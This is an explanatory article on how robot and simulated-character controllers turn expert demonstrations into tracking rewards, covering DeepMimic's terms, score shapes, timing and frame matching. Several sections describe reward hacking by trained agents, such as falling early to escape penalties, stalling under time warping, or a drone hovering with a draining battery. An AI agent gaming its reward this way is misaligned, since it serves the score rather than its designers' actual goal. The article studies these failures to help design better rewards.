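# Turning expert demonstrations into reward functions: moving targets, tracking error and misspecification

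## What does it mean to turn a demonstration into a reward?

In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a machine learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Each recording, or *demonstration*, is a sequence of states, sometimes with the actions the expert took. A state describes where the expert's limbs, vehicle or game character were at one moment. One way to use a demonstration is to turn it into a reward, which is a score the learner receives at every moment. The closer the learner is to where the expert was at that same moment, the higher the reward. A trial-and-error algorithm then searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Engineers train simulated characters and walking robots this way.

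The method is appealing because good scores are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, choice of lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident he could write down the weights. They report that engineers mostly tweak the score until the behaviour looks right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people could show more easily than they could specify.

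### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner, or *agent*, works in a repeating cycle, the *control step*: it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number. The *state* is the description of the situation at one step, such as a pendulum's angle and the speed at which it is turning. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, and a *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. The number that comes back is the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

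$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains these standard definitions at textbook length. The algorithm searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

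The reward alone defines the task, because nobody tells the agent which actions are correct. The usual advice is to reward the outcome and leave the route to the agent. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may become good at that and still lose. A reward made from a demonstration goes against this advice because it rewards the agent for following a particular route. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much of the task consists of following that route.

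### Copy the actions, follow the states, or infer the purpose

The most direct use of a demonstration is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. This takes no reward and no practice, but it does require a record of the actions. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, lists state–action pairs as a requirement. A steering angle is easy to log, but the forces in a gymnast's muscles are not.

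Cloning also has a well-known weakness, which is that its errors can compound. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter from a textbook draft on adaptive control, illustrates this with a driving game. A simple predictor learned a human player's steering well, with errors on new data close to those on its training data, but the car still left the road three or four times a lap. A small steering error put the car somewhere the player had rarely been, the predictor did worse there, and the next error was larger. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ decisions, we would hope for about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes in total, but the guarantee is only of the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. With a thousand decisions and one error per thousand, we would hope for a single mistake, but the guarantee allows for a run that may go wrong almost from the start. More recordings of the same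 kind did not fix the problem, but having the player correct the predictor in situations it had got itself into brought the failures close to zero.

*Tracking* uses the demonstration's states and ignores its actions. The designer puts the states in a list indexed by time, called the *reference trajectory*. At each control step, the entry for that moment is the *target*, and the measured difference between the agent's state and the target is the *tracking error*. The *tracking reward* rises as the error falls. Film or motion capture can supply the data, since tracking doesn't require a record of the expert's muscle activity. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) classes learning from states alone as implicit imitation, in which the agent must work out which actions produce the motion. The agent can only do this by practising, so tracking needs a simulator or a robot that can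 tolerate failures, plus a way to measure the agent's state in the same terms as the expert's. Practice also exposes the agent to the consequences of its own errors during training, which cloning does not.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* treats the demonstration as evidence about what the expert was trying to achieve. The algorithm searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal, or at least likely, and the agent then trains on that reward. Abbeel and Ng's method requires recorded state sequences, a list of features that might matter (a collision, the lane the car is in) and a reinforcement learning algorithm to run on each candidate reward. It also assumes that the expert was trying to maximise some weighted sum of those features, though the expert may not have succeeded.

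The extra machinery produces a reward that may still make sense when circumstances change. Traffic differs on every trip, so a car that repeats yesterday's path will hit something. Abbeel and Ng therefore hold that penalizing departures from a recorded path suits only problems where the task is to mimic that path. That seems right for driving, but it is less obvious for a backflip or a dance, where the motion is most of what anyone wants. Many tasks fall between these cases.

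*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) describes how demonstrations can also supply practice data, a curriculum, or a starting policy for an agent whose reward comes from elsewhere. In those cases the demonstrations help the agent learn the task but don't define it.

### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum experiment in *Robot learning from demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) is an early and unusually clear case of tracking. A pendulum hangs from a hinge in the hand of a human-like robot arm. No motor turns the hinge, so the robot can only get the pendulum upright by moving its hand back and forth to add energy, and it must then keep the pendulum balanced at the top. Anyone watching can tell whether an attempt has worked.

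The researchers recorded a person doing the swing-up and had the arm replay the person's hand motion, but the pendulum did not come up. Replaying a motion is a cruder form of copying than behavioural cloning because it ignores what the pendulum is doing. A swing-up depends on the size and timing of a few pushes. If the arm lags slightly, or the hinge has a little more friction in the robot's grip than in the person's, the pendulum runs short of energy near the top and falls back.

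Atkeson and Schaal then used the same recording as a source of targets. They wrote down a cost for each step, and a planner looked for the sequence of hand movements with the lowest total:

$$(x_k - x_k^d)^T Q\,(x_k - x_k^d) + u_k^T R\,u_k$$

The index $k$ counts steps from the start of the recording. The vector $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, made up of the angle and angular velocity of the pendulum and the position and velocity of the hand. The vector $x_k^d$ is the demonstrated state at the same step, so $x_k - x_k^d$ is the tracking error. The superscript $T$ means "transpose", which lets the vectors multiply out to a single number. $Q$ is a matrix of weights. In the simplest case it has entries only on its diagonal, and the first term is then a sum of squared errors with separate weights for the angle, the hand position, and so on. Because the errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples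 its contribution to the sum. The control $u_k$ is the acceleration that the planner commands for the hand, and $R$ sets the penalty for large accelerations. The negative of the whole expression is a reward. Modern tracking rewards use different formulas but still compare a state with a target.

The cost depends on $k$, so it penalizes a pendulum that reaches a target angle half a second late, because the target has changed by then.

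Only the first term uses the demonstration. It measures distance from the demonstrated state, while the second measures the size of the robot's own command. Neither includes the person's hand acceleration, for two good reasons. The replay had already shown that the person's hand motion did not work on this arm, so penalizing departures from the person's accelerations would pull the planner back towards a known failure. Accelerations are also the least reliable part of a recording of positions, because computing them means differentiating twice, which magnifies small measurement errors. The state still includes the hand's position and velocity, so hand errors still count against a plan, but the planner can trade some of that error for a better match on the pendulum.

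To plan, the robot needed a model that predicted how the pendulum would respond to the hand, and it learned one from its own attempts. The researchers report that planning with a learned model made learning rapid, but refining the model was not enough on its own. The swing-up succeeded after the drag parameter in the planner's model was changed so that the plan would pump in more energy. If the model has heavy drag, the planner produces harder pushes to make up for the expected losses, and if the real pendulum loses less energy than that, the surplus helps carry it to the top. The altered parameter probably described the pendulum less accurately. Atkeson and Schaal present this kind of direct, task-level correction as a way to compensate for errors in the model's structure, which better-fitted parameters would not remove.

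The robot can fairly be described as learning a reward function from the demonstration, but the recording supplies only the targets $x_k^d$. The designer chooses the squared form of the penalty, the weights in $Q$ and $R$, and whether to compare states moment by moment. If $R$ is very large, the plan with the lowest total penalty is to hold the hand still and let the pendulum hang, however good the demonstration was.

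### Misspecification and reward hacking

The *true objective* in this experiment, meaning what the designers wanted, was a pendulum balanced upright. The cost measures how far the pendulum's motion is from one person's swing-up, added over every step. A low cost usually goes with a balanced pendulum, since the person did get the pendulum up and a perfect copy of its motion would too. But a run that ends with the pendulum fallen can have a lower cost than one that ends with it upright. In an invented example, suppose the cost counts only the squared error in the pendulum's angle, in radians, over 100 steps. In one run the pendulum stays within 0.1 of its target for 90 steps, then topples and is off by 1 for the last 10. The total is at most 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 1 = 10.9. In another run the pendulum lags by 0.5 for 60 steps, catches up, and stands exactly upright for the remaining 40. That total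 is 60 × 0.25 = 15. A mirror-image swing-up, starting to the left where the person started to the right, would score worse than either run, even though it also balances the pendulum.

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward and the true objective. In inverse reinforcement learning, the word also covers incorrect assumptions about the demonstrator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the first kind more precisely, calling a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. The cost is misspecified in this sense because it puts the toppling run and the late run in the wrong order.

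*Reward hacking* can occur when an algorithm optimises a misspecified reward. The agent gains more of the specified reward in ways that do worse on the true objective. A planner would have been reward hacking if it had found the late but successful swing-up and then lowered the cost further by moving to the run that topples. The term does not imply that the agent intends to cheat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low.

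A misspecified reward need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this point about a related formal definition, under which a reward is "hackable" if it ranks some policy above one that is truly better. The existence of such a pair doesn't determine whether training produces a good or bad policy. The pendulum cost could rank many runs wrongly, but the robot still got the pendulum up because the planner ended at a run that was good by both that cost and the true objective.

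The robot's early failures were not reward hacking either. The planner had found motions with a low cost in its model, but the real pendulum did not behave like the model. Gammelli and colleagues warn of this in model-based learning generally: an optimiser will favour plans that look good because of the model's errors. Model error and reward hacking can look the same, because either can leave the pendulum hanging down after a plan with a low predicted cost, but they need different fixes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging a measure of the real task separately from the reward, which here would mean recording whether the pendulum was upright after each trial. If it fell and the tracking error measured on the real robot was large, the robot did not do what the cost specified, and the model or the controller needs work. If it fell and the measured error was small, the cost itself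 is at fault.

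## How is a tracking reward computed at each step?

A tracking reward for a whole body follows the same plan as the pendulum's cost function, but it compares many more quantities, in different units. At every control step, the training program looks up the target for the current time and measures the error in several quantities. In most designs, it then converts each error into a score between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum of the scores.

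In *DeepMimic* (2018), Peng, Abbeel and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. They trained simulated characters to copy recorded walks, cartwheels, kicks and flips. Their main character was a humanoid 1.62 metres tall, with 13 rigid parts connected by 12 joints.

### DeepMimic's four terms

The humanoid's policy acts 30 times a second. The backflip recording lasts 1.75 seconds, so 0.7 seconds after the start, the target is the recorded pose 40% of the way through. The policy receives this fraction, called the *phase*, as one of its inputs.

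The program then compares the character with the target in four respects and computes

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, r_i, \qquad r_i = \exp(-k_i E_i)$$

Here $E_i$ is a sum of squared errors, $k_i$ sets how fast the score falls as the error grows, and $w_i$ is the term's weight. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the size of a single error that would cut the term's score to one half if everything else in that term matched.

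| Term | Error | Weight | Scale | Single error that halves the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Rotation between each joint's orientation and its target (radians) | 0.65 | 2 | 0.59 rad, or 34°, at one joint |
| Velocity | Difference in each joint's angular velocity (radians per second) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 rad/s at one joint |
| Hands and feet | Distance of each from its target position (metres) | 0.15 | 40 | 13 cm at one hand or foot |
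| Centre of mass | Distance from its target position (metres) | 0.1 | 10 | 26 cm |

The weights add up to 1, so a perfect match earns 1 per step. The recording contains poses but no velocities, so the program estimates the target velocities from the change between successive poses.

If all 12 joints are off by 0.1 radians (about 6°), the squared errors add up to 0.12 and the pose score is exp(−0.24), or about 0.79. If one joint is off by a full radian and the other eleven are exact, the total error is slightly smaller, but the squared errors add up to 1 and the score drops to exp(−2), or about 0.14. After weighting, the single large error lowers the reward by 0.56, compared with 0.14 for the twelve small ones.

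A hand 5 cm out of place lowers the reward only slightly by comparison. Its score is exp(−0.1), about 0.90, and with a weight of 0.15 the loss is about 0.014 out of a possible 1. Nobody would notice this error in a dance, but it could make a hand reaching for a cup miss it.

The joint angles already determine where the hands and feet are relative to the body, but a separate hands-and-feet term is useful because a small angle error near the trunk can cause a large position error at a hand or foot. If a leg is 0.8 metres long and the hip is 0.1 radians off, the foot ends up about 8 cm from its target. This lowers the reward by about 0.013 through the pose term and about 0.034 through the hands-and-feet term.

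The trained humanoid's reward, averaged over whole episodes, was 0.985 of the maximum for walking, 0.729 for the backflip and 0.485 for a front flip. It is hard to infer the tracking errors from these averages, because many different combinations of errors give the same average.

### What current systems keep and what they add

The exponential form is still standard. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the positions, orientations and velocities of a humanoid robot's body parts, as does *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026). Designers often reuse an existing formula. *QTOP* (2026) uses the unchanged reward design of BeyondMimic, a 2025 tracking system for humanoid robots, and *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) borrows a reward from the same system.

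Recent papers write the score as $\exp(-E/\sigma^2)$ instead of $\exp(-kE)$, so $k = 1/\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ has the same units as the error, and a larger $\sigma$ lowers the score less for the same error.

$E$ is now usually the average squared error over the joints or body parts, where DeepMimic used the sum, so one large miss lowers the score much less. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's robot has 29 joints, and their joint-position term has a $\sigma$ of 0.3 radians. If one joint is off by a full radian and the others match exactly, the average squared error is 1/29 and the score is still about 0.68. In DeepMimic, the same miss gives a score of 0.14.

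Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, ran into this kind of dilution while training a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, but the logged error, averaged over joints and time, was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, or about 4°. Bora used the average to decide when to make the exercise harder, not as the reward, but averaging would dilute the error in a reward in the same way. One of the rewards in *KungfuAthleteBot* avoids this by including the minimum of the cosines of the joint errors, so the worst joint determines that term's value. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's reward has a partial safeguard, because a badly wrong joint usually also moves body parts that other terms measure.

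The new terms mostly concern things that a recording of poses leaves out. A real robot can match a pose while its motors jitter, so Li and colleagues, like Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, subtract a penalty for changing the action sharply from one step to the next. Both groups also subtract a much heavier penalty for pushing a joint past its limit. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman penalise feet that slide or hit the ground too hard. Li and colleagues add a small bonus when a body part that should be touching something carries a force of more than one newton. Motion capture seldom provides reliable contact data, so they take it from a simulated robot that has already performed the motion.

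Researchers agree much less about the weights. *MAPO* (2026) gives the relative positions of the body parts a weight of 20 and a $\sigma$ of 5 cm, while root orientation, body orientation and body velocity each get a weight of 1. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman give body positions a weight of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 30 cm. *MimicX* (2026) shows that, close to a perfect match, the ratio $w/\sigma^2$ determines how much reward a small squared error takes away. For body positions, that ratio is 8,000 per square metre in *MAPO* and about 11 in Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's reward. The designers chose both sets of numbers, whereas other methods try to infer such weights from the demonstrations.

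### Which errors does each kind of score pick up?

The slope of a score is how much it changes for a small change in the error. It matters because the agent learns by comparing attempts. If two attempts with different errors earn almost the same score, random variation elsewhere in the reward can easily hide the difference. As *MimicX* points out, the most common algorithms use only sampled returns and never differentiate the reward, so for them the slope is a guide to how strong the signal will be. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) trains a policy by differentiating through a learned model of the robot, so the slope enters the calculation directly.

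The table shows how much the score for one hand changes per extra millimetre of error. The quadratic score is $-40e^2$, and the exponential is DeepMimic's $\exp(-40e^2)$. The logarithmic score is $-\ln(e^2 + \epsilon)$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, and the linear score is $-e$. A weight could correct the differences in overall size between rows, so the comparison within each row matters more.

| Score | Hand 1 cm off | Hand 10 cm off | Hand 50 cm off |
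|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Exponential | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.000002 |
| Logarithmic | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Linear | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A quadratic score is steepest where the error is largest, which helps an agent that still tracks badly, but the largest errors then dominate the score. It also has no lower limit. If every step brings a penalty and a fall ends the episode, an agent that tracks badly can score better by falling early and avoiding further penalties. Exponential scores are always positive, so an agent that falls gives up reward it could have earned. This suits early termination, which DeepMimic uses when the character falls.

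The exponential has a useful slope only over a middle range of errors. Chen calculates that, for a given $\sigma$, the slope is steepest when the squared error is half of $\sigma^2$. The slope falls to 30% of its peak when the squared error is 2.5 times $\sigma^2$, and to 3.5% at 5 times. For a single hand in DeepMimic, the slope is steepest about 11 cm from the target and falls to 3.5% of its peak at about 35 cm. An untrained character's hand could easily be further away than that, and moving it slightly closer would barely increase the reward.

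Chen therefore makes the policy output a correction to the recorded joint angles, so that even an untrained policy starts near the target. Without this change, training took 23% more iterations to reach the required average score. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested a similar change and found only a modest benefit. Without it, joint and body errors were 5 to 6% higher, and the results for the robot's base were mixed. The two findings are compatible because Chen measured how fast the policy learned, while Amadio and Mingo Hoffman measured its accuracy after 20,000 iterations. A good starting point may matter less after enough training.

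The exponential also gives a weak signal for very small errors. Bora told a simulated humanoid to stand still and scored its speed with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 metres per second. Drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earned 0.85 of the maximum, and the trained robot crept forward whenever it was supposed to stand. Near zero, the loss in score grows with the square of the drift, so if stepping forward makes balancing easier in proportion to the drift, the benefit exceeds the loss for small enough drifts. A quadratic score has the same weakness. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, whose slope stays constant down to zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

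A logarithmic score puts even more emphasis on small errors, since halving the error roughly doubles the slope. A small constant $\epsilon$ inside the logarithm keeps the score finite when the error reaches zero. Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024) use this score in *DTC* for the feet of ANYmal, a four-legged robot that has to step on exact spots when it crosses gaps or stepping stones. They call this "hard" tracking, because only a near-zero error gets the maximum score, and they use a "soft" exponential score for the robot's body. On flat ground the feet landed 2.3 cm from their targets on average. That accuracy can't be credited to the logarithm alone, since giving the policy the joint angles for the next foothold also greatly improved foot placement.

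The steep slope near zero means that the robot can increase its reward by dragging a foot that has landed slightly off target towards the right spot. Jenelten and colleagues prevent this by rewarding each foot at most once per gait cycle, and only when the foot is due to be on the ground and is carrying load.

### Why the start of a motion comes first

The flat part of the exponential also affects the order in which an agent learns a motion. An untrained agent that starts at the beginning of a trajectory is close to the target for the first few steps and then drifts away. Jenelten and colleagues divide the trajectory into a head, a middle and a tail. Early in training, the errors in the middle and tail are so large that reducing them slightly hardly changes the reward, so the policy improves mainly at the head. Once the head errors are small, reducing them further also has little effect on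 the reward, so the middle then has the largest influence, and the tail improves last.

They expect other scores to behave differently. A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere, so the agent would work on the whole trajectory at once. A logarithmic score gets steeper as errors shrink, so the agent would have an incentive to keep improving the start of the trajectory, where errors are smallest.

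This argument is based on the shapes of the curves and assumes that errors grow over time. That seems reasonable when each part of a motion depends on the last, such as a jump followed by a landing. In DTC itself, the trajectories are short because a planner normally computes a new one each time a foot touches down, about every half second. The ordering should also be weaker when training episodes start at many different points in the motion, as in DeepMimic, because the agent then starts some episodes close to the later targets.

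### Adding or multiplying the scores

DeepMimic takes a weighted sum of its four scores, but a designer could multiply them instead. Suppose each of the 12 joints is off by 0.1 radians in angle and 1 radian per second in angular velocity, while both hands, both feet and the centre of mass are each 5 cm from their targets. The four scores are about 0.79 for pose, 0.30 for velocity, 0.67 for hands and feet, and 0.98 for the centre of mass. Their weighted sum is 0.74, while their product is 0.15.

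With a sum, the agent can neglect a term and lose no more than its weight, so a character that ignored the target velocities could still earn 0.9. With a product, one very low score makes the whole reward very low, so the agent has to do well on all four at once. This makes the start of training harder, because at least one score is usually close to zero then, and improving the others earns almost nothing.

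Multiplying the exponentials is the same as taking a single exponential of the summed, scaled errors, $\exp(-\sum_i k_i E_i)$. This form has no weights, so only the scales $k_i$ determine how errors in different units trade off.

DeepMimic already does this *within* each term because it adds up the joint errors before taking the exponential, so one badly wrong joint weakens the signal for all the others. If one joint is a radian off, correcting a 0.1-radian error at another joint raises the pose score by only 0.003, compared with 0.02 if all the other joints were perfect.

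### Scales that tighten during training

A fixed scale $\sigma$ is a compromise between the large errors of early training and the small ones at the end. *MimicX* derives the best scale for a given error, showing that the reward is most sensitive to changes in the error when $\sigma$ equals it. If $\sigma$ is much smaller, the reward is nearly flat and close to 0. If it is much larger, the reward is nearly flat and close to 1. Making the scale stricter therefore strengthens the signal only up to a point.

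Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's standard policy finished training with an average body-position error of 4.4 cm. With their $\sigma$ of 30 cm, an error of that size scores about 0.98, so the policy had little left to gain from that term. With the 5 cm used in *MAPO*, the same error would score about 0.46. But an error of 30 cm, which might be typical early in training, would score practically zero with the smaller $\sigma$.

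In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust the scale during training. They treat this as a *bi-level* optimisation, in which one problem is nested inside another. The inner problem finds a good policy for a given tolerance, and the outer problem chooses the tolerance. In practice, the tolerance follows the current tracking error, so it tightens as the robot improves. They used the method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot on kung fu and dance moves.

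Xie and colleagues compared the adaptive scale with several fixed ones. The adaptive scale performed close to the best on every motion, while the performance of each fixed scale depended on the motion. A well-chosen fixed scale can therefore do about as well on a particular motion, but adapting the scale avoids having to find a new value for each one. The drawback is that scores from different stages of training are no longer comparable. A score of 0.8 late in training can mean a much smaller error than 0.8 at the beginning, so tracking progress requires looking at the errors themselves.

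### What a controlled comparison found

Papers on tracking usually present complete systems, which makes it hard to tell which choices matter. In July 2026 Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tried to separate them. They built a standard configuration for the Unitree G1, trained it on 11,151 human motions converted to fit the robot, and tested it in simulation on 1,024 others. They then changed one design choice at a time, in six areas:

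- the information about the target that the policy receives
- how many past steps it can see
- whether it outputs corrections to the recorded joint angles
- how stiffly the motors respond
- whether random forces push on the hands during training
- whether a "teacher" policy with extra information guides the training

The study used the same reward throughout, so it doesn't show which weights or scales work best. It does show how much the rest of the system matters once a reward is chosen. No version fell in any of the test motions, so the comparison was based on accuracy.

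Removing the last ten steps from the input made the largest difference. It raised errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base by 38 to 50%, and joint and body errors by 10 to 17%. Doubling the history to twenty steps did not consistently reduce the errors.

Removing the target joint velocities from the policy's input also made every measured error worse, by 7 to 15%. The reward still scored joint velocity. The training program computes the reward from the full target, but the policy has only its own inputs and apparently could not reconstruct the missing velocities from the recent past. A designer who adds a term to the reward should therefore check that the policy can observe what the term measures.

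Stiffer motors gave mixed results for accuracy but raised peak torque by 13%, and by 41% in the upper body. The teacher brought only small gains. Training with random hand forces barely changed the tracking errors in simulation, but on the real robot it reduced the elbow's sag under a 4 kg hand load from 15.5° to 6.6°, in one trial of each policy.

The researchers also retrained TWIST2, a complete tracking system from another group, on the same motions. Its error in body position was 10% lower than their standard policy's, but its error in body orientation was 51% higher and its error in joint velocity was 81% higher. TWIST2 differs from their system in too many ways to attribute these results to its reward. Which system tracks better depends on how much a task needs accurate positions, orientations or joint velocities.

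## What happens when the agent is early or late?

A tracking reward compares the agent with the target for the current moment, so the reward for a pose depends on when the agent is in it. For example, if a walking cycle starts with the left foot forward, a character in that pose gets the full reward at the start but very little half a cycle later, when the target has the right foot forward.

A policy that observes only the character's body may be unable to tell these moments apart. It then gets different rewards for what looks like the same situation, and can at best learn a compromise. The policy can sometimes infer the time from the body, since a leg swinging forward in mid-stride belongs to one part of a normal walk. But a dancer who holds a pose for two seconds looks the same throughout, and after a stumble the body may not match any point in the recording. The designer therefore has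 to include the time in the policy's input.

### Ways of telling the time

The simplest way to tell the policy which moment of the recording it should match is to give it the phase, as DeepMimic does. For a repeating motion such as a walk, the phase goes back to 0 at the end of each cycle. The policy isn't given the target pose, so it has to learn from the reward which pose belongs with a phase of 0.4. This works for a single recording, but a policy that follows thousands of motions needs more information, because a phase of 0.4 corresponds to a different pose in each.

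Such policies usually receive the target itself. A target pose can still leave the timing unclear, because a swinging leg passes through the same angle on its way forward and on its way back. The target's velocity distinguishes the two. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman suggest that their policy tracked worse without target velocities partly because it lost this phase information.

A third option is to give the policy a window of future targets so it can prepare for them. *MoViC* (2026), a system that controls a humanoid robot from live video, describes each target with 52 numbers, so ten targets take 520. In tests, information about upcoming targets improved tracking, and adding a compact summary of ten future targets to the next target worked at least as well as adding all ten in full. In live copying, though, the future poses don't exist yet, so the robot has to predict them or run slightly behind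 the person.

The time signal also has to stay correct. *MotionSkill* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated robots with walking controllers that accept a phase as input. The demonstration ran at 0.8 times its recorded speed for ten seconds and then at 1.2 times. When each controller's internal clock was aligned with the demonstration only once, at the start, the correlation between the robot's foot movements and the demonstrator's was between −0.14 and 0.10. When the controller received the demonstration's phase at every step, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.89. The controllers' weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the timing signal. Three of the four robots still walked forward successfully when the clock was set only once, but they were out of step with the demonstration.

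### How much does lateness cost?

Suppose the target for one joint is $A\sin(\omega t)$, where $A$ is the size of the swing, $\omega$ sets its speed, and one cycle takes $T = 2\pi/\omega$ seconds. An agent that holds the joint still at the midpoint has an error of $A\sin(\omega t)$. Since $\sin^2$ averages one half over a cycle, the agent's mean squared error is $A^2/2$.

Another agent copies the swing perfectly but $d$ seconds late. Its error is

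$$A\sin(\omega t) - A\sin(\omega(t-d)) = 2A\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\omega d}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\omega t - \tfrac{\omega d}{2}\right)$$

This error is also a swing, of size $2A\sin(\omega d/2)$, so the mean squared error is

$$2A^2\sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega d}{2}\right)$$

The two agents tie when $\sin(\omega d/2) = 1/2$, which gives $d = T/6$. A copy that is more than a sixth of a cycle late therefore scores worse than no motion at all, until it is so late that it is nearly in step with the next cycle. Being early by the same amount has the same effect on the score.

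| Delay, as a share of one cycle | Mean squared error, compared with standing still |
|---|---|
| 1/20 | 10% |
| 1/10 | 38% |
| 1/6 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 200% |
| 1/2 | 400% |

DeepMimic's walk cycle lasts 1.26 seconds, and its break-even delay is about 0.21 seconds, or six control steps. The running cycle lasts 0.80 seconds, and its break-even delay is about 0.13 seconds, or four control steps.

The one-sixth figure holds for any score that falls as the error grows, including DeepMimic's exponential, and not only for squared error. The swings in both agents' errors have the same shape, so the agent with the larger swing scores worse.

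An agent that cannot avoid a delay can improve its score by moving less. If it swings by $B$ instead of $A$, its mean squared error is $A^2/2 + B^2/2 - AB\cos(\omega d)$, which is lowest at $B = A\cos(\omega d)$. The best swing is half the demonstrated size when the agent is a sixth of a cycle late, and zero when it is a quarter of a cycle late. A robot whose movements are too small may therefore have a problem with delay, even if it has learned the motion correctly.

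Lateness also distorts evaluation. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains humanoid locomotion from human motion data. Small timing differences would inflate the error, so it stretches and compresses the time axes before comparing a robot with its reference. This is a good test of whether the robot has the right movement, but a robot that is always late would also pass, so the delay is worth reporting separately.

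### Letting the policy change the clock

In DeepMimic, a character pushed off balance has to recover and also catch up with the reference motion, which has kept advancing. The phase advances linearly with time, so the policy cannot adjust the timing of the motion. Peng and colleagues listed this among their method's limitations and thought that removing the restriction could produce more natural recoveries.

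In *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the policy change the clock's speed. Their system, AdaMimic, adapts a single recorded jump or racket swing to new distances and heights. A longer jump usually needs more time in the air, which a fixed clock doesn't allow, so an extra network adjusts how far the phase advances at each step, from 0.25 to 2 times the normal amount. Because the phase never stops, the policy can't freeze the motion at an easy pose and collect reward there indefinitely.

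In simulation, the average position error at selected poses, such as take-off and landing, was 200 mm with a fixed clock and 95 mm with the full system. The full system also has a network that corrects the robot's actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the clock alone. The success rate barely changed, from 85.7% to 86.8%. On a real robot, in the harder variants of five tasks, the full system succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts and the fixed-clock version in 22.

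A flexible clock can also make learning harder. When Huang and colleagues added one to a DeepMimic-style baseline, its position error rose from 134 to 183 mm. AdaMimic first learns to track with a fixed clock, then freezes that policy and learns timing adjustments on top of it.

### Rewarding progress along a path

A designer can also remove the clock altogether. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, did this for simulated animals and robots that had to follow a path on the ground. Their reward for one step has the form

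$$r_t = -\alpha\, e_t + \beta\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ is the agent's distance from the nearest segment of the path, $s_t$ is how far along that segment it is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. An agent that stumbles loses only the progress it would have made, and it can carry on from where it is. The agent has no reason to keep to the expert's pace, because going faster earns more reward per step.

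This approach suits a path on the ground, where "further along" is easy to measure. A nearest-segment rule could still fail where a path crosses itself. At the middle of a figure of eight, for example, the agent could turn onto a later part of the path and skip a loop. Whole-body motions often return to similar poses, so they need a better record of what the agent has already done.

### Matching frames after the event

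Some rewards are computed only after the agent has finished an attempt, by matching its frames to frames of the demonstration. The agent loses reward according to the distance between matched frames. The matching rules determine which deviations from the demonstration go unpenalized.

*Optimal transport* gives equal weight to every frame within the agent's video and within the demonstration, then matches the two sets of frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ignores order. In its example, an agent on a small grid should visit a series of positions clockwise. An agent that goes counterclockwise visits them in reverse but gets the same reward, because the frames are the same. Ignoring order would be a serious flaw in a task where a robot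 has to pick up a stick before using it to push a bottle.

*Dynamic time warping*, a method long used in speech recognition, respects the order of frames. It matches the first frames with each other and the last frames with each other, and never goes backwards in between. One frame can match several, which allows for differences in speed. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) puts the warping distance directly into the reward to preserve the order of events in each animal's trajectory, and combines it with a reward for touching a target.

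Because many of the agent's frames can match the same demonstration frame, the agent can stall. Suppose a demonstration has three frames, at positions 0, 2 and 4 on a line, and the agent has nine frames and moves at most one unit at a time. A sensible agent goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and stays at 4. Its frames at 1 and 3 are each one unit from the nearest demonstrated position, so its total cost is 2. A stalling agent goes 0, 1, 2, waits at 2 through the eighth frame, and moves to 3 in the ninth. Its total cost is also 2, for the same reason, although it never reaches 4. Huey and colleagues give a similar counterexample on a grid, and also saw a robot arm get stuck partway through pulling a lever.

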